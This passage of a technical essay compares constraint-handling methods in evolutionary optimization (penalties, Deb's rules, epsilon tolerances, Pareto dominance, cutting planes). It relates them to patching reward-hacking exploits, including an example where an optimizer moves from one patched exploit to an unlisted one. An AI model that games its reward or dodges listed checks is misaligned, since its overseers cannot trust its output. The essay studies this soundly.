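The death penalty is simple, requires little computation, and works reasonably well when much of the search space is feasible. But it uses no information from infeasible candidates, so a search that starts without any feasible ones has nothing to guide it. In one well-known test problem, about 0.7% of the space is feasible, so a random population of 50 has a 70% chance of containing no feasible candidate. When Coit and Smith compared the death penalty with an adaptive penalty on a tightly constrained reliability problem, the adaptive penalty converged better and found better solutions.

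### How heavy should a penalty be?

According to the *minimum penalty rule*, a penalty should be as low as possible, just above the level at which an infeasible solution would become optimal. The table shows why, using the earlier problem of minimizing $(x-2)^2$ subject to $x \le 1$, where a proportional penalty needs a weight of at least 2. It lists the penalized cost of four candidates at three weights, with ranks in parentheses.

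| Candidate | Cost | Violation | Weight 1 | Weight 2.1 | Weight 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | 4 | 0 | 4 (4th) | 4 (4th) | 4 (2nd) |
| $x = 0.9$ | 1.21 | 0 | 1.21 (3rd) | 1.21 (2nd) | 1.21 (1st) |
| $x = 1.1$ | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.91 (1st) | 1.02 (1st) | 10.81 (3rd) |
| $x = 2$ | 0 | 1 | 1.00 (2nd) | 2.10 (3rd) | 100 (4th) |

At a penalty weight of 1, the two infeasible candidates rank first, and the search stays on the wrong side of the limit. At 2.1, the two candidates closest to the limit rank first. If the algorithm keeps both and crossover averages them, the result is exactly $x = 1$. At 100, the candidate at 1.1 ranks below $x = 0$, which is feasible but a poor solution. If the algorithm keeps only the top two, it drops 1.1, which it needed to produce $x = 1$ by averaging.

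A weight that is too high therefore pushes the population into the feasible region and keeps it from following the boundary, where many constrained optima lie. If the feasible region consists of separate pieces, the population also gets stuck in one of them, because the candidates in between are penalized too heavily. The rule is hard to apply because users rarely know where the boundary is.

*An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* (Deb, 1998) demonstrates both errors on a welded-beam design problem with four variables, five constraints and a best-known cost of 2.38. Deb ran a genetic algorithm (a common kind of evolutionary algorithm) 50 times at each penalty weight. At a weight of 1, 13 runs found no feasible design in 40,080 evaluations, and only three runs came within 10% of the best-known cost. At larger weights, all 50 runs found feasible designs, but most ended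 more than 50% above the best-known cost. Deb attributes this to the first feasible design having such an advantage over the rest of the population that its copies soon take over.

Coello Coello summarizes four guidelines for designing penalties from a 1989 study of genetic algorithms by Richardson and colleagues. The most important is that penalties based on the distance from feasibility perform better than those based only on the number of violated constraints. A design that exceeds its stress limit by 1% and one that exceeds it by 300% each violate one constraint, so a penalty based on the count treats them equally. For the same reason, the second guideline is that such a penalty is unlikely to lead the search to any solution when a problem has few constraints and few feasible solutions.

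The other two guidelines concern the size of the penalty. Richardson and colleagues suggested calculating it from the maximum and expected "completion cost", a measure of how far a candidate is from feasibility. The penalty should be close to the expected completion cost but should not often fall below it, or the search may find no solution. Coello Coello notes that the completion cost can be hard to estimate.

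A method by Kuri Morales is a partial counterexample to the guidelines. It gives an infeasible candidate a penalty of up to one billion, reduced by an equal share for each constraint satisfied, regardless of how far the candidate is from satisfying the others. The method solved several difficult problems. On one problem, however, the first generation contained no feasible candidates, and a separate run of the algorithm had to supply the starting population. This is the sort of failure that the guidelines predict. The patch loop's penalties are also based on the number of violations, not their size, when each detector outputs only whether its exploit is present.

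### Deb's three rules

By the mid-1990s, researchers had many penalty schemes and no reliable way to choose among them. According to Deb, Michalewicz and Schoenauer compared several and found that each worked well on some problems and badly on others, so they recommended going back to simple static penalties. Deb instead changed how the algorithm compares candidates. His method, which reached its journal version in 2000, uses *tournament selection*, in which the algorithm picks two candidates at random and keeps the better one. Three rules decide which is better:

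1. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
2. Between two feasible candidates, the one with the lower cost wins.
3. Between two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller total violation wins.

A penalty weight is an exchange rate between cost and violation. Deb's rules need no exchange rate because no comparison uses both quantities. The algorithm doesn't even have to calculate the cost of an infeasible design, which nobody could build anyway. The same order results from the fitness function

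$$F(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is feasible,}\\ f_{\max} + \sum_i v_i(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the cost of the worst feasible candidate in the current population, or zero if there are none.

Deb's rules still require a decision about how to weight the constraints. The third rule adds up violations that may be in different units, so Deb first rescales the constraints. Exceeding any limit by 10% then counts as 0.1, whether it is a stress limit of 13,600 or something else. A designer who considers one constraint more urgent than another would need a different scale.

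In the table above, the rules give the same order as a weight of 100. More generally, for any finite population, a large enough weight on the total violation reproduces Deb's order, apart from ties, so the rules are in effect a penalty with an infinite weight. Such a weight would make a gradient method unusable, but its steepness does no harm in tournament selection, which uses only the order of the candidates. However, the near miss at $x = 1.1$ still loses to $x = 0$, so the rules share the other disadvantage of a very heavy penalty.

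Deb tested the method on nine problems, with 50 runs for each version of the algorithm. The table shows results from the main text of his paper, mostly for the best version.

| Problem | Variables | Constraints | Best-known cost | Result with Deb's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 13.59 | 58% of runs within 1% |
| 2 | 5 | 38 | −1.905 | All 50 runs better than this; new best −1.915 |
| 3 | 13 | 9 | −15 | 38 runs within 1%, before adding mutation |
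| 4 | 8 | 6 | 7,049.3 | Best run 0.15% above the optimum |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 680.630 | Best 680.634, worst 680.651 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | −30,665.5 | 47 runs within 1% |
| 7 | 5 | 3 (equalities) | 0.05395 | 19 runs within 1% |
| 8 | 10 | 8 | 24.306 | 41 runs within 1% |
| Welded beam | 4 | 5 | 2.381 | All 50 runs within 0.1% |

Many of these results improved on earlier ones. On problem 8, a minimization problem, a penalty method with several levels of violation had produced a median objective value of 29.26 and a worst of 36.06 over 10 runs. With about the same number of evaluations, Deb's median was 24.41 and his worst was 25.08. On problem 4, the best result among seven earlier methods was 4.66% above the optimum.

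However, besides changing the comparison rules, Deb represented each variable as a real number instead of a string of bits, and used crossover and mutation operators designed for real numbers. When he applied his rules to the welded beam with the old bit strings, no run came within 50% of the best-known cost, and the median cost with measures to preserve diversity was 8.90, almost four times the best known. The heavily penalized runs with bit strings had also done badly, as one would expect if the rules act like an infinite penalty weight. Much of the improvement on the welded beam therefore came from the new representation and operators.

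Deb made a cleaner comparison with an earlier method by Powell and Skolnick, using the same real-number algorithm for both. Their method also ranks every feasible candidate above every infeasible one, but it compares infeasible candidates by objective value plus a weighted penalty. On problem 1, with a weight of 1, their method found no feasible solution in 11 of 50 runs, while Deb's found one every time. In some of the failed runs, the population gathered around an infeasible point near the unconstrained minimum. On problem 2, Powell and Skolnick's method performed about as well as Deb's when the weight was large. These experiments show that Deb's rules can save the user from searching for a weight, but not that they outperform the earlier method with a well-chosen weight.

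*Constraint-handling in nature-inspired numerical optimization* (Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello, 2011) attributes the popularity of Deb's rules to the ease of combining them with many algorithms without adding parameters. *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (2022) gives the same reason. The 2011 paper also describes a study in which Liu and colleagues used both a static penalty and feasibility rules in one algorithm. The static penalty needed different values for each test problem.

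### Keeping useful infeasible solutions

The main objection to Deb's rules is that they discard infeasible solutions that could help the search. In *A quantitative pairwise comparison-based constraint handling technique for constrained optimization*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that a candidate just outside the feasible region may have a much better objective value than a feasible one and be much closer to the optimum, yet the rules rank it below every feasible candidate, however poor.

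The practical symptom is *premature convergence*, in which the population becomes nearly uniform before it reaches the optimum. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello found it repeatedly in studies of feasibility rules. It was common in particle swarm optimization, where candidates move toward the best positions found so far, so several teams had to add random mutation. In one case, mutation was not enough, and the researchers added a second population and an operator that perturbs candidates. Brest instead replaced the worst candidates with new random ones at regular intervals. Many of these repairs added parameters, so part of the tuning that Deb had removed returned in another form.

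Deb had anticipated the loss of diversity and used *niching* to limit it. When two feasible candidates meet in a tournament, the algorithm measures the distance between them after rescaling each variable to its allowed range. If the distance is below 0.1, the candidate with the lower objective value wins. Otherwise, the algorithm draws another opponent for the first candidate. If it finds no feasible opponent close enough after checking a number of candidates equal to a quarter of the population size, the first candidate wins by default. Feasible candidates in different places can therefore survive together, even if some have higher objective values.

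On problem 5, every run without niching or mutation had stopped improving by about generation 577, and extending the runs to 5,000 generations made no difference. With niching, the search kept finding better solutions. On problem 8, niching made little difference, while mutation greatly improved the results. Niching only partly answers the objection, because it protects diversity among feasible candidates, and a candidate just outside the boundary still ranks below all of them.

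#### Stochastic ranking

Runarsson and Yao proposed *stochastic ranking* in 2000. It sometimes ignores feasibility, so that an infeasible candidate with a low cost has a chance to survive. Huang and colleagues describe the procedure, which works like sorting a list by repeatedly swapping neighbors:

1. Put the candidates in a list and start with the first two.
2. If both are feasible, compare their costs.
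3. If at least one is infeasible, compare their costs with probability $p$ and their violations otherwise.
4. Swap the two if they are in the wrong order by the chosen measure, then move on to the next pair of neighbors.
5. At the end of the list, start again from the top, and repeat for a set number of passes.

With $p = 0$, the procedure compares violations whenever a candidate is infeasible, as Deb's rules do. With $p = 1$, it ignores the constraints. Suppose $p = 0.45$ and the near miss at $x = 1.1$ is next to $x = 0.9$ in the list. The near miss has the lower cost, so it has a 45% chance of ranking ahead. To move far up a list of feasible candidates, it must win many such comparisons, so feasible candidates usually remain near the top. But the candidate at $x = 2$ would have the same 45% chance against $x = 0.9$, although its violation is ten times as large, because the size of a violation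 matters only when both candidates are infeasible.

Runarsson and Yao later concluded, in the chapter *Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, that choosing a penalty method amounts to choosing a selection scheme, which explains how a heavy penalty and Deb's rules can be equivalent. They reported that stochastic ranking performed very well on a set of benchmark functions, and thought this was because it added few local optima to those the objective already had. Stochastic ranking soon became a standard of comparison. Wang et al. (2007), in *An Adaptive Tradeoff Model for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, treated populations differently depending on whether none, some or all of their members were feasible. On 13 test functions, their algorithm was competitive with or better than leading methods, including stochastic ranking.

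#### The epsilon-constrained method

Takahama and Sakai's approach takes the size of the violation into account directly. Takahama and Sakai (2005), in *Constrained Optimization by Applying the α Constrained Method*, compared candidates by how well they satisfied the constraints. Their related *epsilon-constrained method* sets a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and compares two candidates as follows:

1. If both violations are at most $\varepsilon$, the lower cost wins.
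2. If the two violations are equal, the lower cost wins.
3. In every other case, the smaller violation wins.

With $\varepsilon = 0$, these are Deb's rules, and with an infinite $\varepsilon$, only the objective value matters. A tolerance of 0.2 puts the near miss at $x = 1.1$ first among the four candidates and leaves $x = 2$ last. But if the tolerance stayed at 0.2, the search would end at $x = 1.2$, which breaks the limit. The user therefore starts with a positive tolerance and reduces it to zero during the run, so infeasible candidates can guide the search early on but can't be its final answer.

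In 2006, Takahama and Sakai combined the method with *differential evolution*, an evolutionary algorithm that creates candidates by adding differences between existing ones. They tested it on 24 constrained problems and reported stable, efficient searches. The algorithm also used gradients of the constraints to repair infeasible candidates, and it preserved the candidates closest to feasibility. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of the tolerance.

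Users must now choose a schedule for reducing $\varepsilon$, and that choice can go wrong. According to *ε-Constrained Differential Evolution Using an Adaptive ε-Level Control Method*, the usual exponential schedule works poorly when the optimum lies near the boundary of the feasible region, which is when slightly infeasible candidates should be most useful. The paper proposes adapting $\varepsilon$ during the search instead. Even so, *Combined fitness–violation epsilon constraint handling for differential evolution* (Stanovov, Akhmedova and Semenkin, 2020) describes the epsilon-constrained method as state of the art for both single-objective and multi-objective problems.

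### Which methods lead now?

The highest-scoring entry in the constrained-optimization track of the 2025 IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation competition is a form of differential evolution that uses an epsilon tolerance. *RDEx-CSOP* (Tao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm and compares it with the three other entries in the released competition package. The benchmark has 28 problems with 30 variables each, and every algorithm gets 25 runs per problem with up to 600,000 evaluations per run.

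RDEx-CSOP derives its tolerance, $\varepsilon$, from the violations in the current population. At the start, it sorts its 600 candidates by violation and sets $\varepsilon$ to the 480th smallest, which is very lenient. Halfway through the run, the population has shrunk to about 302, and $\varepsilon$ is the 60th smallest violation. After 80% of the evaluations, $\varepsilon$ becomes zero, and from then on the algorithm compares candidates by Deb's rules, except that it breaks ties in violation by cost. The user no longer has to guess a tolerance in the units of the problem, but how fast the tolerance shrinks and the 80% cutoff are still design choices.

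The competition score combines speed, accuracy and constraint satisfaction.

| Algorithm | Total score | Speed | Accuracy | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDEx-CSOP | **53,680.5** | **44,437.0** | 3,440.0 | 5,803.5 |
| RDEx | 49,155.0 | 39,695.5 | **3,730.5** | 5,729.0 |
| UDEIII | 30,545.0 | 22,368.5 | 3,093.0 | 5,083.5 |
| CL-SRDE | 28,805.5 | 19,673.0 | 3,245.5 | **5,887.0** |

RDEx-CSOP won mainly because it reached the target quality sooner. RDEx, an earlier version of the algorithm, scored higher for accuracy, and CL-SRDE scored highest on constraints. Tao and colleagues tested the final solutions with a measure that puts feasible results first and found no significant difference among the four algorithms ($p = 0.408$). The time needed to reach the target did differ significantly ($p = 0.0000026$).

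The ranking also changes from problem to problem. On final quality, RDEx-CSOP was significantly better than UDEIII on 16 of the 28 problems and significantly worse on eight. On problem 16, UDEIII averaged 0 and RDEx-CSOP 19.9, where lower is better. On problem 18, UDEIII averaged about 8,000 and RDEx-CSOP 36.5. The entries also differ in how they create candidates and adjust their own settings, so the competition ranks whole algorithms and can't establish which way of handling constraints is best.

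Huang and colleagues objected to Deb's first rule, which ranks every feasible candidate above every infeasible one, and tried to give cost and violation equal standing. For each pair of candidates, their method grades the differences in cost and violation on separate scales, then adds the two grades. They report that algorithms using it found feasible optima faster and more reliably on two standard benchmark sets, from 2006 and 2017. But in the case they work out in detail, the method still follows Deb's first rule, because it assigns feasible candidates a large negative violation that no difference in cost can outweigh. Cost can override violation only when both candidates are infeasible.

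## Does treating constraints as separate objectives work better than penalizing them?

Penalties and Deb's rules both put all candidates into a single order. Another approach keeps the cost $f$ and the total violation $v$ apart and minimizes both:

$$\min_x \bigl(f(x),\ v(x)\bigr), \qquad v(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i(x).$$

The algorithm then compares candidates by *Pareto dominance*. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If neither dominates, the algorithm can keep both. No comparison trades cost against violation, so the user doesn't need a penalty weight. All feasible solutions have zero violation, so the one with the lowest cost dominates the other feasible ones, and the user takes it at the end of the run.

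The table applies the three approaches to the earlier problem of minimizing $(x-2)^2$ subject to $x \le 1$.

| Candidate | Cost | Violation | Penalty, weight 2.1 | Deb's rules | Pareto dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | 4 | 0 | 4th | 2nd | 4th |
| $x = 0.9$ | 1.21 | 0 | 2nd | 1st | Joint 1st |
| $x = 1.1$ | 0.81 | 0.1 | 1st | 3rd | Joint 1st |
| $x = 2$ | 0 | 1 | 3rd | 4th | Joint 1st |

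Pareto dominance eliminates only $x = 0$, because 0.9 is also feasible and has a lower cost. It keeps $x = 1.1$, which breaks the limit slightly, but it also keeps $x = 2$, which breaks it by the most. No candidate can dominate $x = 2$, because every other value has a higher cost.

Some methods treat each constraint as its own objective. However, *Helper and Equivalent Objectives* (Xu, He and Shang, 2019) reports that the most widely used version has just two objectives, the original objective and the total constraint violation.

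### Search bias

The *Pareto set* contains every solution that no other solution dominates. In the example, it is the range from 1 to 2, because any reduction in violation within that range raises the cost. The constrained solution, $x = 1$, is one end of that range.

Suppose the search has a candidate at 1.8 and produces a new one at 1.7. With a penalty weight of 2.1, the penalized cost falls from 1.72 to 1.56, so the new candidate ranks higher under a penalty method. Under Pareto dominance, neither candidate ranks above the other, and the same would be true if the new candidate were at 1.9, farther from the feasible region. The penalty therefore biases the search toward the feasible region, which Pareto dominance does not do here.

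In *Evolutionary search and constraint violations* (2004), Runarsson and Yao, who devised stochastic ranking, argued that different penalty functions bias the search in different ways and that a multi-objective formulation can eliminate this bias. They illustrated the different search behaviors on an artificial test function, then compared the multi-objective approach with a standard penalty method on common benchmark problems. They concluded that multi-objective methods were neither efficient nor effective for constrained problems in practice. Their 2005 work also found that unbiased multi-objective search performed poorly.

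One reason is that the Pareto set can be far larger than the set of correct answers. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the task is to minimize $x$ between −1000 and 1000, subject to $\sin(\pi x/1200) \ge 0$. The only correct answer is $x = 0$, but the Pareto set also includes −1000 and every value between −200 and 0. An algorithm that tries to cover this set spends most of its effort on infeasible solutions. Pareto sets also tend to become more complex as the number of variables grows. None of the algorithms in the 2017 and 2018 IEEE constrained-optimization competitions, whose problems had up to 100 variables, used multi-objective optimization.

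### Pareto dominance with help

Cai and Wang (2006) got much better results in *A Multiobjective Optimization-Based Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Optimization*. Their algorithm creates ten new candidates per generation and finds those that no other new candidate dominates. The more successful of its two main versions then replaces a member of the population with one of these candidates that dominates it.

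They ran the algorithm 50 times on each of 13 benchmark functions, with 350,000 evaluations per run. It found the optimum in every run on 12 functions and in 48 of 50 runs on the other. On one tightly constrained function, stochastic ranking had found a feasible solution in only 6 of 30 runs, while the new algorithm found the optimum every time. The closest competitor, an improved version of stochastic ranking also by Runarsson and Yao, matched most of these results but did not consistently reach the optimum on four functions.

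Besides Pareto dominance, the algorithm relies on an archive of infeasible candidates. When all ten new candidates are infeasible, it archives the one with the smallest violation. At regular intervals, it replaces a few random members of the population with archived candidates, which pushes the population toward feasibility. Cai and Wang also tested the algorithm without this archive.

| Number of functions | With the archive | Without the archive |
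|---|---|---|
| 6 | Optimum in all 50 runs | No feasible solution |
| 3 | Optimum in all 50 runs | Feasible solutions, but not the optimum |
| 3 | Optimum in all 50 runs | Optimum in all 50 runs |
| 1 | Optimum in 48 runs | About the same |

On the six functions in the first row, new candidates couldn't enter the population because either an existing member dominated them or neither dominated the other, as with 1.7 and 1.8 above. This agrees with Runarsson and Yao's finding. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello had earlier compared four multi-objective methods and also concluded that such methods need additional mechanisms.

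Equality constraints caused another problem. On one function, the algorithm's feasible candidates couldn't replace infeasible members that had lower objective values. Cai and Wang therefore made the algorithm switch to Deb's rules whenever the whole population was infeasible and its members hardly differed. So on some of the hardest problems, their multi-objective algorithm ends its run by ranking feasible solutions above infeasible ones, whatever their objective values.

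The comparison with other algorithms also has a weakness, because the researchers chose one setting of the crossover operator separately for each function after trial runs, with values from 3 to 11. They acknowledge this dependence on the problem as a limitation.

### Where the Pareto approach is provably faster

The best theoretical evidence for the Pareto approach comes from problems where a solution is a subset of $n$ items. *On Constrained Boolean Pareto Optimization* (Qian, Yu and Zhou, 2015) compares two simple algorithms on such problems. Both represent a subset as $n$ bits and create a new one by flipping each bit with probability $1/n$.

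- The penalty algorithm holds one subset, and replaces it if the new one has an equal or lower penalized cost.
- The Pareto algorithm holds a collection of subsets, none of which dominates another. It picks one at random to change, adds the result unless a subset in the collection dominates it, and removes any subsets that are no better than the new one on either objective.

Since a heavy enough penalty is equivalent to Deb's rules, a result against the penalty algorithm also counts against them.

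#### Minimum matroid optimization

A *matroid* is a structure in which adding the cheapest useful item at each step leads to the cheapest complete set. A familiar example is the *minimum spanning tree*, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Let $r$ be the number of items in a complete set and $w_{\max}$ the highest cost of any item. Qian and colleagues measured running time by the expected number of evaluations and proved these bounds:

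$$\text{Pareto: } O\bigl(rn(\log n + \log w_{\max} + r)\bigr), \qquad \text{penalty: } \Omega\bigl(r^2 n(\log n + \log w_{\max})\bigr).$$

Ignoring constant factors, the Pareto algorithm needs at most the first bound on any problem of this kind, while the penalty algorithm needs at least the second on its worst problem. The Pareto algorithm's worst case is therefore better by a factor of at least about $\min\{\log n + \log w_{\max},\ r\}$.

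A network of three towns shows why. Suppose a link between A and B costs 1, between B and C costs 2, and between A and C costs 3. The best network is AB and BC, for a total of 3. The penalty algorithm can't improve a network of AB and AC, which costs 4, by changing one link at a time. Dropping either link disconnects a town, and adding BC raises the cost to 6. The algorithm must replace AC with BC in a single step. With $n$ possible links, a particular pair of changes has a probability of about $1/n^2$, compared with about $1/n$ for a single change.

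The Pareto algorithm can also keep AB on its own, which costs 1 and leaves one town unconnected. It can then reach the best network in a single change by adding BC.

The general proof has two phases. In the first, the algorithm reaches the empty set, because removing an item from the cheapest subset in its collection always gives a cheaper one, which nothing in the collection can dominate. In the second, it builds up from the empty set. If it holds the cheapest subset with $k$ useful items, adding the cheapest remaining useful item gives the cheapest subset with $k+1$. The algorithm keeps each of these subsets, or an equally good one, until it reaches a complete set. Every step but the last ends in an infeasible solution, which the penalty algorithm would reject once it had found a feasible one.

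The proven advantage can be modest. The lower bound for the penalty algorithm comes from a network of $m$ points with about $m^2$ links, where it needs on the order of $n^2 \log m$ evaluations. With the same values, the Pareto bound is $n^2$, which is smaller by a factor of $\log m$.

#### Minimum cost coverage

The gap is much larger for *minimum cost coverage*, where the task is to reach a required level of coverage at the lowest cost, and each added item contributes less as coverage grows. Choosing where to place sensors is an example. No known algorithm solves all of these NP-hard problems exactly in a reasonable time, so Qian and colleagues asked how long it takes to get within a certain factor of the lowest cost. For a task with $m$ separate elements to cover, the factor is $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, or about 5.2 for 100 elements.

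The Pareto algorithm achieves this in

$$O\bigl(Nn(\log n + \log w_{\max} + N)\bigr)$$

expected evaluations, where $N$ is the number of distinct coverage levels below the target. For at least one problem, the penalty algorithm needs exponential time to do as well.

A greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the set with the lowest weight per newly covered element, has the same guarantee, but the Pareto algorithm can find better solutions. In one example with 90 elements and 99 available sets, the greedy solution has a total weight of 26.4, while the best has 9.09. The Pareto algorithm finds the best solution in $O(n^2 \log n)$ evaluations, and the penalty algorithm finds it in $O(n^3 \log n)$. Both figures are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the penalty algorithm is slower on this example.

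The proofs compare worst cases, and a typical problem may be easier for either algorithm. Besides comparing solutions differently, one algorithm keeps a single subset while the other keeps many, so part of the advantage may come from having more starting points.

### One limit or every trade-off

Keeping many trade-offs can also be wasteful. *Theoretical Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (Zheng, 2024) studies strings of $n$ bits with two scores to maximize. The first score is the number of ones. The second counts ones in the first $n-k$ positions and zeros in the last $k$. The scores therefore conflict only in the last $k$ positions, which gives $k+1$ best trade-offs. In the constrained version, the goal is to maximize the first score while keeping the second at least $\varepsilon$. The table gives upper bounds on the expected number of evaluations, for $k \ge 1$.

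| Goal | Penalty method, with suitable weights | Pareto methods |
|---|---|---|
| Best solution for one limit | $O(n \ln n)$ | $O(kn \ln n)$ |
| Every best trade-off | $O(kn \ln n)$, in $k+1$ runs | $O(kn \ln n)$, in one run |

If the designer wants every trade-off, the two approaches have asymptotically equal running-time bounds. If the designer has already chosen a limit, the Pareto bound is larger by a factor of about $k$, because the algorithm finds $k+1$ answers and the designer uses only one. Zheng accepts the extra time in exchange for a method that is easy to set up.

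Setting up the penalty is harder, because the weight must exceed $1/(\varepsilon + 1 - \lceil\varepsilon\rceil)$, where $\lceil\varepsilon\rceil$ is $\varepsilon$ rounded up. With ten bits, four of them in conflict, any weight above 1 works for a limit of 8. A limit of 7.1 allows the same solutions, since scores are whole numbers, but the weight must be above 10. A solution with a score of 7 now misses the limit by only 0.1, so its penalty is much smaller. Pareto dominance gives the same result for both limits, because it uses only the order of the violations, not their size.

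If an exploit must never occur, the designer has already set the limit at zero. Solutions that allow some of the exploit are then useful only if they help the search find one that allows none. A designer who hasn't decided how many harmless requests a model may refuse might well want to see all the trade-offs.

### When does a bias toward feasibility help?

Whether a bias toward feasible solutions helps depends largely on the route to the solution. In the problems that Qian and colleagues studied, a short route runs through infeasible solutions, and a feasibility-first rule blocks it. The algorithm also keeps few subsets, at most one for each level of violation and never more than $r+1$ for a spanning tree. When the variables are continuous, there can be infinitely many trade-offs, and equality constraints can make the feasible region extremely small. A search without a bias may then never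 reach that region, as the experiment without the archive showed.

A strong bias toward feasible solutions can also hurt the search on continuous problems. In another example from Xu and colleagues, the task is to minimize $x$ between −500 and 3000, subject to $\sin(\pi x/1000) \ge 0$. The feasible values run from 0 to 1000 and from 2000 to 3000, and the solution is 0. Each mutation changes $x$ by less than 1. If the search starts at 2000 and follows Deb's rules, it stays there forever, because every lower value within reach is infeasible.

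No fixed penalty weight solves this problem either, if the penalty is proportional to the violation. With a weight below about 318, the search crosses the gap but continues past 0 to −500, which has a lower penalized cost. With a weight above 500, the optimum is in the right place, but the search can't leave 2000. With a weight in between, the optimum is in the wrong place and the search still can't leave 2000.

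Xu and colleagues solve this by using two objectives, one that follows Deb's rules and one that is just the cost, and keeping the best candidate on each. The candidate with the lowest cost can move down through the infeasible values. When it reaches 1000, it also becomes the best by Deb's rules, and the search can continue from there to 0. They proved that, under their conditions, adding such an objective never increases the expected time to cross a gap of this kind, and can reduce it. The proof requires one of the objectives to have the constrained solution as its optimum, so it doesn't cover methods that use only cost and violation.

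They then built a practical algorithm, HECO-DE, by changing the objectives of an algorithm that had placed fourth in the 2017 and 2018 competitions, while keeping most of its search operators. HECO-DE ranked first among nine algorithms in the 2019 competition. It gives the raw cost some weight early in the run and reduces that weight to zero by the end. The search can therefore cross infeasible regions at first but is increasingly biased toward the constrained solution. The epsilon-constrained method described earlier follows a similar schedule.

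Combining approaches in this way is now common. *Decoupling Constraints from Two Directions for Evolutionary Constrained Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) reports that most newer algorithms for constrained problems with several objectives incorporate older ideas, including penalties, feasibility-first rules, stochastic ranking and separate objectives for constraint violation.

#### When a known limit changes

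Stored trade-offs are also useful if the designer later changes a limit. *Single- and Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms for the Knapsack Problem* (2020) tested this on packing the most valuable items into a bag whose capacity keeps changing. The multi-objective algorithms, which stored feasible and infeasible solutions over the range of capacities they were likely to need, outperformed an algorithm that stored only one solution. *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020) reports significantly better results from such methods if the changes are not too large or frequent. *Multitask Pareto Optimization for Monotone Submodular Problems with Dynamic Constraints* (2026) analyzes several problems with changing limits together, and its proof also goes through the empty set.

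Lowering the acceptable refusal rate from 5% to 3% is a change of this kind. Adding a detector for a newly discovered exploit is different, because the algorithm chose which solutions to store without measuring that exploit. The collection may contain a solution that avoids the exploit, but nothing in the method makes this likely.

### A known list and a measurable violation

All of these methods need a measure of violation, and a crude one can remove much of the difference between them. *REFINE* (2026) evolves written strategies for sorting security alerts and counts a strategy as feasible only if its recall, the share of real threats it catches, is 1.0. The paper criticizes feasibility-first ranking for treating a recall of 0.875 the same as 0.75, which discards strategies that are one rule away from being feasible. Feasibility-first ranking does this only when violation is measured as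 yes or no. If violation were measured as the shortfall in recall, Deb's third rule would rank 0.875 higher.

Many exploit detectors report only whether an exploit occurred. A single detector of this kind gives only two levels of violation, so the Pareto set contains at most two distinct trade-offs: the best score without the exploit and the best score with it. The search has no intermediate levels to guide it from one to the other.

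The methods also require someone to list the constraints in advance. For example, Tao and colleagues' competition-winning algorithm averages violations over the listed constraints, so violating an unlisted requirement doesn't change the average. *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization* (2015) calls a constraint *hidden* if it isn't given explicitly to the solver. It notes that nobody can quantify such a constraint in advance, because "we do not know what to quantify", and that a violation may go unnoticed. Comparing penalties, feasibility-first rules and Pareto methods can therefore help a designer decide how to enforce a patch, but it can't show whether the list of patches is complete.

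In the earlier example with four programs, a penalty on exploit A alone led the optimizer to exploit B. The other two methods do no better. Deb's rules choose B because it has the highest score among the programs that violate no listed constraint. B also Pareto-dominates the honest program, so a Pareto-based algorithm discards the only program the designer wants.

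## When does adding one constraint per discovered failure provably end?

The four-program example needs three patches because exactly three exploits outscore the honest program. A counting argument extends this to any finite set of outputs. Suppose that in each round the optimizer finds the highest-scoring output, and the inspector recognizes it if it is an exploit. Suppose also that each patch pushes the exploit's score below that of the best intended behavior without lowering the score of any intended behavior. A patched exploit can then never score highest again. If $N$ exploits originally outscore the best intended behavior, the loop ends after at most $N$ patches.

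This bound is too large to be useful if each patch rules out only one output. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can write $50{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{94}$, different replies of 20 tokens. Even if only one in $10^{50}$ of them were an exploit that outscored honest work, the designer might need $10^{44}$ patches. *Inductive Synthesis for Probabilistic Programs Reaches New Horizons* (2021) describes a small case of this problem in automated programming, where each failure rules out only the candidate that produced it, so the search continues until it finds the right one by chance.

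A patch therefore has to cover many outputs at once. If the exploits fall into 40 families and each patch penalizes a whole family, 40 patches are enough, no matter how many outputs each family contains. But a broad patch can also penalize intended behavior, as when the detector for exploit C flagged the honest program. Three established methods add constraints only as failures appear, and researchers have worked out when each one succeeds. All three depend on an *oracle*, a procedure that finds a violation whenever one exists.

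### Kelley's cutting planes

Kelley's method, from 1960, applies to convex problems. Suppose the goal is to minimize a linear cost subject to $g(x) \le 0$, where $g$ is convex and differentiable. The loop, as Serrano, Schwarz and Gleixner (2019) describe it in *On the Relation between the Extended Supporting Hyperplane Algorithm and Kelley's Cutting Plane Algorithm*, runs as follows:

1. Start with a polytope (a region with flat sides) that contains every feasible point.
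2. Find the point $x_k$ in the polytope with the lowest cost.
3. If $g(x_k) \le 0$, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the constraint $g(x_k) + \nabla g(x_k)\cdot(x - x_k) \le 0$ and return to step 2.

The left side of the new constraint is the tangent to $g$ at $x_k$. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so every feasible point satisfies the new constraint. The point $x_k$ violates it, because the left side there equals $g(x_k)$, which is positive. Each cut therefore removes the latest failure and everything else on the wrong side of a flat boundary. The oracle takes little computation, since it only calculates $g$ and its slope at one point.

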